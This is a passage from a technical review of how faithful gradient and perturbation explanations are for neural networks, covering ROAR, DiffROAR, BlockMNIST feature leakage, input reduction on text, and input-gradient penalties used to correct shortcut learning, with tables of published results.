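A good replacement should remove information without making the image unnatural, but Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements trade one goal off against the other. They propose using an artificial image that produces zero activations in the network's penultimate layer. This improves the tradeoff but makes the test specific to one network.

Poolpol and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for a random ranking and three of their methods. "Attention masking" makes the transformer ignore a patch, so nothing has to replace the patch.

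| Ranking | Black patches | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method looks much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The black patches were darker than anything in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think the network's reaction to these unnatural patches hid the differences between methods. They did not test plain gradients or LIME. The classifier was only 57% accurate, although an explanation can still be faithful to a poor classifier.

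For time series, the choice of replacement data can reverse a result. Menadjiev and colleagues scored explanations by replacing stretches of a signal, once with realistic regenerated data and once with unrealistic data. On synthetic signals, their own method scored 0.872 with realistic replacements and −0.184 with unrealistic ones. The method also uses realistic replacements to compute its explanations, which gave it an advantage in the first test.

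### Retraining and randomised weights

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to address the problem of unnatural images. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions from every training and test image, then trained a new network of the same design on the modified training images. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, report that several methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random rankings in this test.

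ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises a bird by its beak, although the wings would have been enough. If an explanation correctly marks the beak and the beak is removed, the new network can learn to use the wings instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the features are positive in one class and negative in the other. Every feature is then equally informative, so no ranking can do better than any other.

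In a simpler check, parameter randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and looked at whether the explanation changed. A related check is to train the network on random labels. Shah and colleagues recount that plain gradients pass these checks on images, while maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients change too little. One likely reason is that both methods multiply by the input, so the object's outline stays visible whatever the weights are.

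A faithful explanation must pass this check, but passing is far from sufficient. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and output the result as a saliency map. The map would pass because it would change completely with the weights, but it would contain no useful information about the prediction.

### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues modified ROAR to test whether pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares two newly trained networks:

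$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with the top } k\% \;-\; \text{accuracy with the bottom } k\%.$$

The first network receives only the $k\%$ of pixel values with the largest gradients in each image, and the second receives only the $k\%$ with the smallest. All other values are set to zero. A positive result supports the gradient's ranking, a random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification.

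To get the ranking, they trained a network on the complete images and computed the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit for each image. They then built the two sets of masked images, trained a new network on each set and measured its accuracy on test images masked in the same way. They repeated this for values of $k$ from 5% upwards and averaged five runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 contains 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes.

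| Images and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two hidden layers | positive | positive, by 10 to 30 points more at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two hidden layers | about zero for most $k$ | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below 40% | positive |

In the ordinary networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. Adversarial training fixed this, and training against larger attacks increased the score further.

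Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros. They also found the same pattern with the gradient of the training loss, so the shift problem of single logits does not explain it. But not every design had negative scores. At $k$ = 20%, ordinary networks scored about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception-v3 and 1 for VGG-11, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. So a nearly useless ranking seems more typical than a strongly reversed one.

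Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, which is that it assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. The mask may also reveal the class, since the positions of the remaining pixels depend on the image. In an image of a shoe, for instance, the remaining pixels could trace the shoe's outline even if their colours were uninformative. A firmer test needs images for which the correct explanation is known.

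### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two 28×28-pixel blocks in random order. The "signal" block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The "null" block contains a square crossed by lines and has no information about the class. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. A map of what the prediction depends on should therefore mark only the digit.

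In ordinary networks, the gradients highlighted both blocks. This was true of a simple network and a ResNet-18, and also when the task used other pairs of digits or all ten digits. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients highlighted the digit and left the null block almost blank.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks then marked only the digit. So in the original version, the gradients had marked the null block because *other* images have a digit in that position. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

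Drawing the strokes of a digit in the null block might well change the score, and the gradient correctly measures sensitivity to such changes. Shah and colleagues concede that the result seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a user who sees marks on the null block will wrongly conclude that the block is relevant to the prediction.

Perturbation doesn't automatically solve the problem. In ordinary networks, occlusion with patches of 5 or 10 pixels also marked the null block, as did SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and two other methods. Removing the whole block left the predictions unchanged, but occlusion measures changes in the score, which can rise or fall without changing the label. Patches can also cut through the square and leave shapes that the network never saw in training. None of these methods marked the null block in adversarially trained networks. Shah and colleagues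 did not test LIME, which removes larger regions and might have given different results.

### A theorem about feature leakage

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers. To make one, choose a label $y$, either 1 or −1, and choose a block $j$ at random from the first half of the blocks. The input is then

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\; \ldots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \ldots,\; \eta g_d\,],$$

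where $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1, each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1, and $\eta$ is smaller than $1/(10d)$. Only block $j$ contains information about the label. The other blocks in the first half could have contained it but don't, and those in the second half never do.

The theorem concerns infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the data as large as the limit on its weights allows. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a maximum-margin classifier for which the gradient of the loss has the same positive length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks matter somewhere in the dataset, but not which of them matters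 for a given input.

The theorem doesn't rule out other maximum-margin classifiers without leakage, so it needs experimental support. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the simplest case, which has no noise. Each input has ten numbers, of which one of the first five is 1 or −1 and the other nine are 0. The network classified every test input correctly, and its gradient gave equal weight to each of the first five positions.

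The score $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ behaves the same way. If the third number is 1 and the others are 0, the score is 1 and the derivative is 1 for all five positions. Setting the third number to zero lowers the score to 0, while setting any of the others to zero changes nothing. Occlusion and gradient × input therefore both correctly credit only the third number. They lose this advantage in BlockMNIST, where the null block isn't empty.

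This example also shows how adversarial training can stop leakage. Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering the first five numbers by this amount changes the score from 1 to −0.75, so the label flips. A network can resist the attack by ignoring small values, for example with

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\, x_i - 0.5) - \max(0,\, -x_i - 0.5)\big].$$

The same attack now leaves a score of 0.15, and the label does not change. At the original input, the derivative is 1 for the third position and 0 for the others. When Shah and colleagues trained their network against attacks of this size, its gradient also singled out the correct position.

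### Removing words from text

Removal seems easier to define for text, since one can delete a word. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) define a word's importance by occlusion, as the drop in the predicted label's probability when the word is left out. To save time, they approximated this drop with gradient × input, summed over the components of the word's embedding, and they report that this selected the same words for removal as leaving out each word in turn. So for finding a sentence's least important word, a form of the gradient was as good as the perturbation method.

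Their technique, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same. They also tried removing other words with low importance to find the shortest possible result. The words that remain don't always justify the answer. For example, one model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla, and input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

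Feng and colleagues tested models that answer questions about a text, answer questions about a picture, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and asked people to solve either the original or the reduced version.

| Task | Average words left | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
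| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs, "neutral" | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The averages for the sentence pairs combine all three labels. People also chose the reduced versions about as often as versions of the same length with random words removed.

These results don't prove that the gradient was unfaithful. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. A person needs that word, because the paragraph mentions two teams that practised in different places, but the model's confidence hardly changed without it. The low importance score therefore correctly reflected a flaw in the model. Leaving out each word in turn would have revealed the same flaw.

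Scores for single words can still mislead because they change when other words are removed. In a question about who had won a free advertisement, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. This also casts doubt on deletion tests, which soon reduce the input to fragments like "did" and then rely on the model's confidence in them. Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by training the models to be less certain about reduced inputs. For questions about a text, the average length after reduction rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

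### Recent comparisons

Researchers usually consider gradient methods faster but less faithful than occlusion methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents this view as background and adds that gradient methods do particularly badly on some designs, such as convolutional networks.

Direct measurements only partly support the view. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares the plain gradient with LIME (1,000 altered copies, 80 superpixels) and other methods. The pointing game measures how often the highest attribution falls on the object. Pixel flipping and selectivity both measure how fast the model's output drops as the test removes the features with the highest attributions, so lower scores are better.

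| Method | Pointing game | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 5.83 | 4.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 4.43 |

LIME was far better at pointing to the object, but that test measures plausibility, like the earlier bounding-box scores. In the removal tests, the difference was small. LIME's selectivity score was 5% better than the gradient's, while its pixel-flipping score was slightly worse and within the gradient's margin of error. SmoothGrad beat both methods on both removal tests by a wider margin. Much of the plain gradient's weakness may therefore come from how local it is, and averaging gradients over a larger neighbourhood may help more than switching to LIME. LIME may also have been at a disadvantage in pixel flipping, because it gives every pixel in a superpixel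 the same score and the test has to break the ties.

Methods that search for important regions do much better on deletion and insertion tests. Gu and colleagues compared a greedy search with LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method related to Grad-CAM, on yes-or-no questions about photographs. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the search had an insertion area of 0.93 and a deletion area of 0.37. LLaVA-CAM had 0.77 for both, so by this measure its ranking was no better than chance. A random ranking also gives equal areas on average, because both tests then show the model random sets of regions of every size.

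The search has an advantage, though, because it chooses regions by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that search methods optimise quantities aligned with faithfulness scores. We still learn something about the model if a few regions are enough to restore its answer. But the comparison is better evidence of which method finds such regions than of which method better explains the model's answer on the original, complete image.

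Gu and colleagues also tested whether showing the model only selected regions of a picture would correct its wrong answers. A single mask from TRACE corrected 94% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers. LLaVA-CAM corrected 70%, even though the test tried masks of many sizes from its ranking. Search is therefore the better tool for finding which part of a picture could support the right answer.

Another approach is to compare explanations with known equations. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables. They used the system's equations to calculate separate reference answers for sensitivity methods, such as the plain gradient, and for attribution methods, such as integrated gradients. They conclude that the two families measure different things and don't approximate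 a single true explanation.

They also found that the network's explanations could be furthest from the references where its forecasts were best. The gradient is still faithful in these cases because it gives the network's slopes exactly, but the network can predict the right values with the wrong slopes. This network forecasts numbers instead of choosing between classes, but a classifier could have the same problem.

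### Choosing a method

The gradient is the natural choice for finding which small changes to an input would raise or lower the score. Perturbation methods can only approximate that answer, but they are the fallback when there is no usable gradient.

Occlusion or LIME is a better choice for finding which parts of an input would weaken the prediction if removed. Ideally, the user should try at least two replacements for the removed part and be wary of any region whose importance depends on the replacement. If the features come in groups, as the flower measurements do, the user can sensibly remove the whole group at once. For an adversarially trained image network, the plain gradient may also be good enough for this purpose, judging by DiffROAR and BlockMNIST.

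If the user suspects a particular feature, testing it is better than ranking all the features. For Decoy MNIST, one could give the grey square each of the ten shades from the training set and run the network on each version. This takes ten forward passes per image and shows directly whether the predicted digit changes with the shade.

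## Can a model be corrected by penalising its input gradients?

If changing the square's shade changes the predicted digit, the next step is to stop the network from using the square. Ross and colleagues retrain the network with a penalty on the input gradient for features it should ignore. This also tests the gradient as an explanation. If shrinking a feature's gradient makes the predictions stop depending on that feature, the gradient was tracking something the network used. The penalty worked almost perfectly on their own datasets, but later experiments gave more mixed results, partly because a network can rely on a feature even when its gradient for that feature is tiny.

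### The loss function

An annotator marks the irrelevant features of each training input. If feature $d$ of input $n$ is irrelevant, $A_{nd}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the $\theta_i$ are the network's weights.

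The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is low when the correct classes get high probabilities. The second adds up the squared gradients on the marked features. These are gradients of the summed log probabilities, which don't flatten out far from the decision boundary. The third, known as weight decay, keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on relevant features, because those gradients should often be small far from the boundary and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

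The gradient penalty can distinguish between models that fit the training data equally well. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1 in one class and both −1 in the other, and the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The weights $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ all give the same training scores, and so the same cross-entropy. If the annotator marks $x_2$ as irrelevant, the penalty for each example is $\lambda_1 (1-2p)^2 w_2^2$, which is 0, $0.58\lambda_1$ and $2.32\lambda_1$ for these three models. Weight decay alone would favour $(1, 1)$, but a strong enough gradient penalty favours $(2, 0)$, which ignores $x_2$.

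The factor $(1-2p)^2$ also allows an unwanted solution, since the penalty vanishes if the model gives every input a probability of 0.5. Ross and colleagues found that a network does no better than random guessing if $\lambda_1$ is too large.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of this loss with respect to each weight. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so differentiating it gives mixed second derivatives, $\partial^2/\partial\theta_i\,\partial x_{nd}$. These are generally not zero, even in a ReLU network, because changing a weight changes the input gradient. The software therefore has to differentiate through the backward pass. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025), which uses a different gradient penalty to train image generators, notes that this requires keeping the record of operations that produced the gradient.

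If the annotator marks every feature, the method resembles the penalty on all input gradients that Drucker and LeCun used in 1992. Their paper, *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation*, showed that this penalty can improve accuracy on new data. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* uses such a penalty to defend networks against adversarial changes, and reports robustness comparable to or better than that from adversarial training. *DREG* (2026) includes a penalty on all input gradients as a baseline, but gets better results by penalising the derivatives of individual layers.

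The usual way to choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ is by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading feature, a model that uses it will look best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal at the start of training. In most of their experiments this meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$, with $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$. Test accuracy was highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

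### Results on the constructed datasets

On Decoy MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. On Iris-Cancer, test accuracy became almost the same with and without the flower measurements. Both results are good evidence that the gradients reflected features the networks used.

For Iris-Cancer, deleting the four flower columns would have been simpler. A penalty is more useful when the irrelevant features differ between inputs, as with a square in a random corner. Ross and colleagues also prefer a penalty to deletion because annotations may be imprecise, and a penalty only discourages the model from using a feature.

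On Toy Colors, penalising the gradients on the corners made the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included annotated examples. With intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

Annotations can also make up for a lack of data. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients of every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Penalising only the corner gradients lowered accuracy when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because its three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, while the corners can match in only four.

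*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) confirms that a few dozen annotated examples are enough on Decoy MNIST. It also applies the penalty to a network that has already learned to use the square, and accuracy drops sharply, then recovers.

### Finding other models without annotations

Often nobody knows which features a model should ignore. For these cases, Ross and colleagues propose a search that produces several accurate models, and an expert can then choose among them.

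1. Train a network without the penalty and compute its gradient at every training input.
2. For each input, mark the features whose derivatives are at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. With the usual choice of $c = 0.67$, this marks about 2–5% of the features.
3. Train another network with the penalty on the marked features.
4. Add its largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

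On Toy Colors, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected, since no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although it was given no information about the square. Some later networks went back to using the square. On Iris-Cancer, later networks were less accurate in training but more accurate on the test set without the flower measurements. On the newsgroup posts, the most important words changed from one network to the next and mostly remained plausible, but test accuracy was unstable.

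The search doesn't identify which model is right. It found better models here because the first network used the misleading feature, which was the easiest to learn, and the second had to avoid it. If the first network had used the digit, the search would have pushed the second towards the square. Ross and colleagues say that the search has covered the space of possible models once accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. That seems too strong, because the models it finds depend on $c$, on $\lambda_1$ and on which features the earlier networks happened to use.

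### A flat gradient can hide a large effect

The penalty only applies at the training inputs. Suppose a misleading feature $x$ is always 0 or 1 in training, and the score contains

$$5\max(0,\, x - 0.4) - 5\max(0,\, x - 0.6).$$

The derivative is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero for every training input. But the expression rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so the feature can still determine the label. Two hidden units are enough to compute the expression.

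In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved that in Gaussian process regression with two features, the fitted function can still change with the second feature even when its derivative with respect to that feature is fixed at zero at every training input. The change is guaranteed to be small only if the model strongly favours smooth functions. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, penalising the vertical derivative. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay straightened it.

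A network's gradients on the irrelevant features can also be small because its gradients are small everywhere. Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a decoy that reveals the label and the two halves can swap places. They compared the gradient penalty with perturbation training, which teaches the network to give the right answer even when the irrelevant features change.

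| Training method | Gradient length on the decoy | Relative to the digit | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Perturbation training | 6.7 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Both | both measures low | both measures low | 95% |

The gradient penalty made the decoy's gradient about 3,000 times smaller than perturbation training did, but the network was no more accurate. The penalty had also flattened the network's response to the digit. To check whether a model ignores a feature, a user should therefore compare that feature's gradient with those of the relevant features, and also change the feature by a realistic amount to see whether the output changes. Relying on the gradient alone is also risky because training can make a model's explanations misleading.

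### How much of the improvement comes from weight decay?

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, varied the weight decay and the share of training images with annotations. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy with the gradient penalty and several related methods fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but didn't change with the share of annotated images. They suspect that weight decay is the main reason these methods work, or at least indispensable to them.

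Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without their gradient penalty, so weight decay alone can't explain the rise in accuracy from 55% to 96%. The penalty must have contributed, though it may have needed weight decay to extend its effect beyond the training inputs. This matters because a rise caused mostly by weight decay would be little evidence that the gradient tracked what the network used.

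Ghitu and colleagues made a second dataset by adding coloured patches to photographs of skin lesions. On this dataset, accuracy did fall slightly for most methods when a smaller share of the images was annotated. The annotations seem to matter more when the task is harder.

### X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested the penalty on chest X-rays. In the first task, a network had to recognise enlarged hearts in images from two sources. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in testing 90% came from the other. In the second, it had to recognise pneumonia, and most of the sick patients were X-rayed from one direction in training and from the opposite direction in testing. A network that relies on the source or the direction will therefore do badly on the test.

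They compared Ross and colleagues' penalty with two alternatives. GradMask penalises the input gradient of the difference between the two logits, but only outside the relevant region. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside that region and penalises the resulting change in the network's internal activations, so its penalty uses no input gradients. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, and the overlap between the largest input gradients and the relevant region.

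| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

In Viviano and colleagues' experiment, Ross and colleagues' penalty didn't improve the predictions, but it also hardly changed the gradients, so the experiment doesn't show what suppressing them would have done. One possible reason the gradients hardly changed is that Viviano and colleagues tried penalty strengths only between 0.0001 and 10, whereas Ross and colleagues usually used 1000. The strengths aren't directly comparable, though, because the two studies used different images and networks.

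The other two methods are more informative. GradMask moved the gradients towards the relevant region in both tasks, but raised the pneumonia network's performance only to chance. ActDiff raised that network's AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell slightly. Viviano and colleagues conclude that better gradient maps and better predictions are only weakly related on real images, although they occurred together on an artificial dataset where the misleading feature was a box in a corner.

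They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. If one hospital's machine produces slightly brighter images, for example, the difference appears inside the lungs as well as outside them, so no penalty on the pixels outside the lungs would stop the model from using it.

### Comparisons with other methods

Ghitu and colleagues also propose a stronger penalty. They vary the irrelevant features within a certain range and penalise the largest change in the gradient, rather than using the gradient only at the training input. In the example with two ReLU units, a range from 0 to 0.5 would include the steep part. Finding the largest change exactly is intractable for large networks, so they offer three approximations: random sampling, an adversarial search, and a calculated upper bound.

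The next table gives each model's accuracy on the group of inputs where it did worst. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the photographs of benign lesions show coloured patches. In the plant dataset, networks tend to use the background instead of the leaf. "Combined" means the gradient penalty together with perturbation training.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Combined | Upper bound |
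|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| Skin lesions with added patches | 48% | 68% | 70% | 78% |
| ISIC | 52% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
| Plants | 53% | 65% | 76% | 82% |

The original penalty beat ordinary training on all four datasets, but ordinary training had no weight decay here, so some of the gain may come from that difference. The plant results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for the gradient penalty. On ISIC, the penalty improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy from 82% to 73%. Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches.

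Replacing the plain gradient with SmoothGrad didn't fix the penalty, and changed worst-group accuracy by less than four points on each dataset. The upper bound worked much better, but on Decoy MNIST and the lesions with added patches its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the size of the network. The adversarial search is easier to apply to large models. On film reviews with a misleading word added to each, it reached 83% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65% for the original penalty and almost zero for ordinary training.

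Other methods penalise gradients inside the network, which may help when the misleading feature has no fixed location. RR-ClArC, for example, first finds a direction $v$ in a hidden layer that separates images with the feature from images without it. It then penalises the model's sensitivity to that direction, $\nabla_a f(a)^\top v$, where $a$ is the vector of the layer's activations. The gradient $\nabla_a f(a)$ is an input gradient for the later part of the network, which takes $a$ as its input.

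Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared RR-ClArC with four other ways of correcting image classifiers when training data is scarce and misleading correlations are very strong. They found that methods based on explanations generally did better than two standard methods that rebalance groups of images. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images to change the model's prediction and adds them to the training data. Bender had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study didn't include Ross and colleagues' penalty on pixels.

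### Bad and missing annotations

Delzer and Bender found that many methods depend on labels marking which images contain the misleading feature. People often can't label enough images by hand, and an automatic tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Choosing a method's settings was also unreliable, because the validation data contained too few images that broke the usual correlation.

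When the penalty applies to pixels, which pixels are annotated also matters. Ghitu and colleagues tested their own method with deliberately faulty masks. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also suppressed relevant features, while masks that were too small had little effect. The method still worked with annotations for only a fifth of the training images, so they advise making masks accurate before making more of them.

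A correct mask also covers only the features someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues warn that if a model has several misleading features available, suppressing one can make it rely more on another. The gradient may then help find that other feature. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports that explanations of a model corrected with the penalty showed that it was using dark corners in the images, which nobody had known about.

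Penalising input gradients can train a model to ignore a feature, but not to use it correctly. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had better outcomes because they had received better care. Penalising the gradient for asthma would stop the model from predicting lower risk for these patients, but the model would then treat them as if asthma added no risk. Ross and colleagues suggest that future annotations could specify whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.
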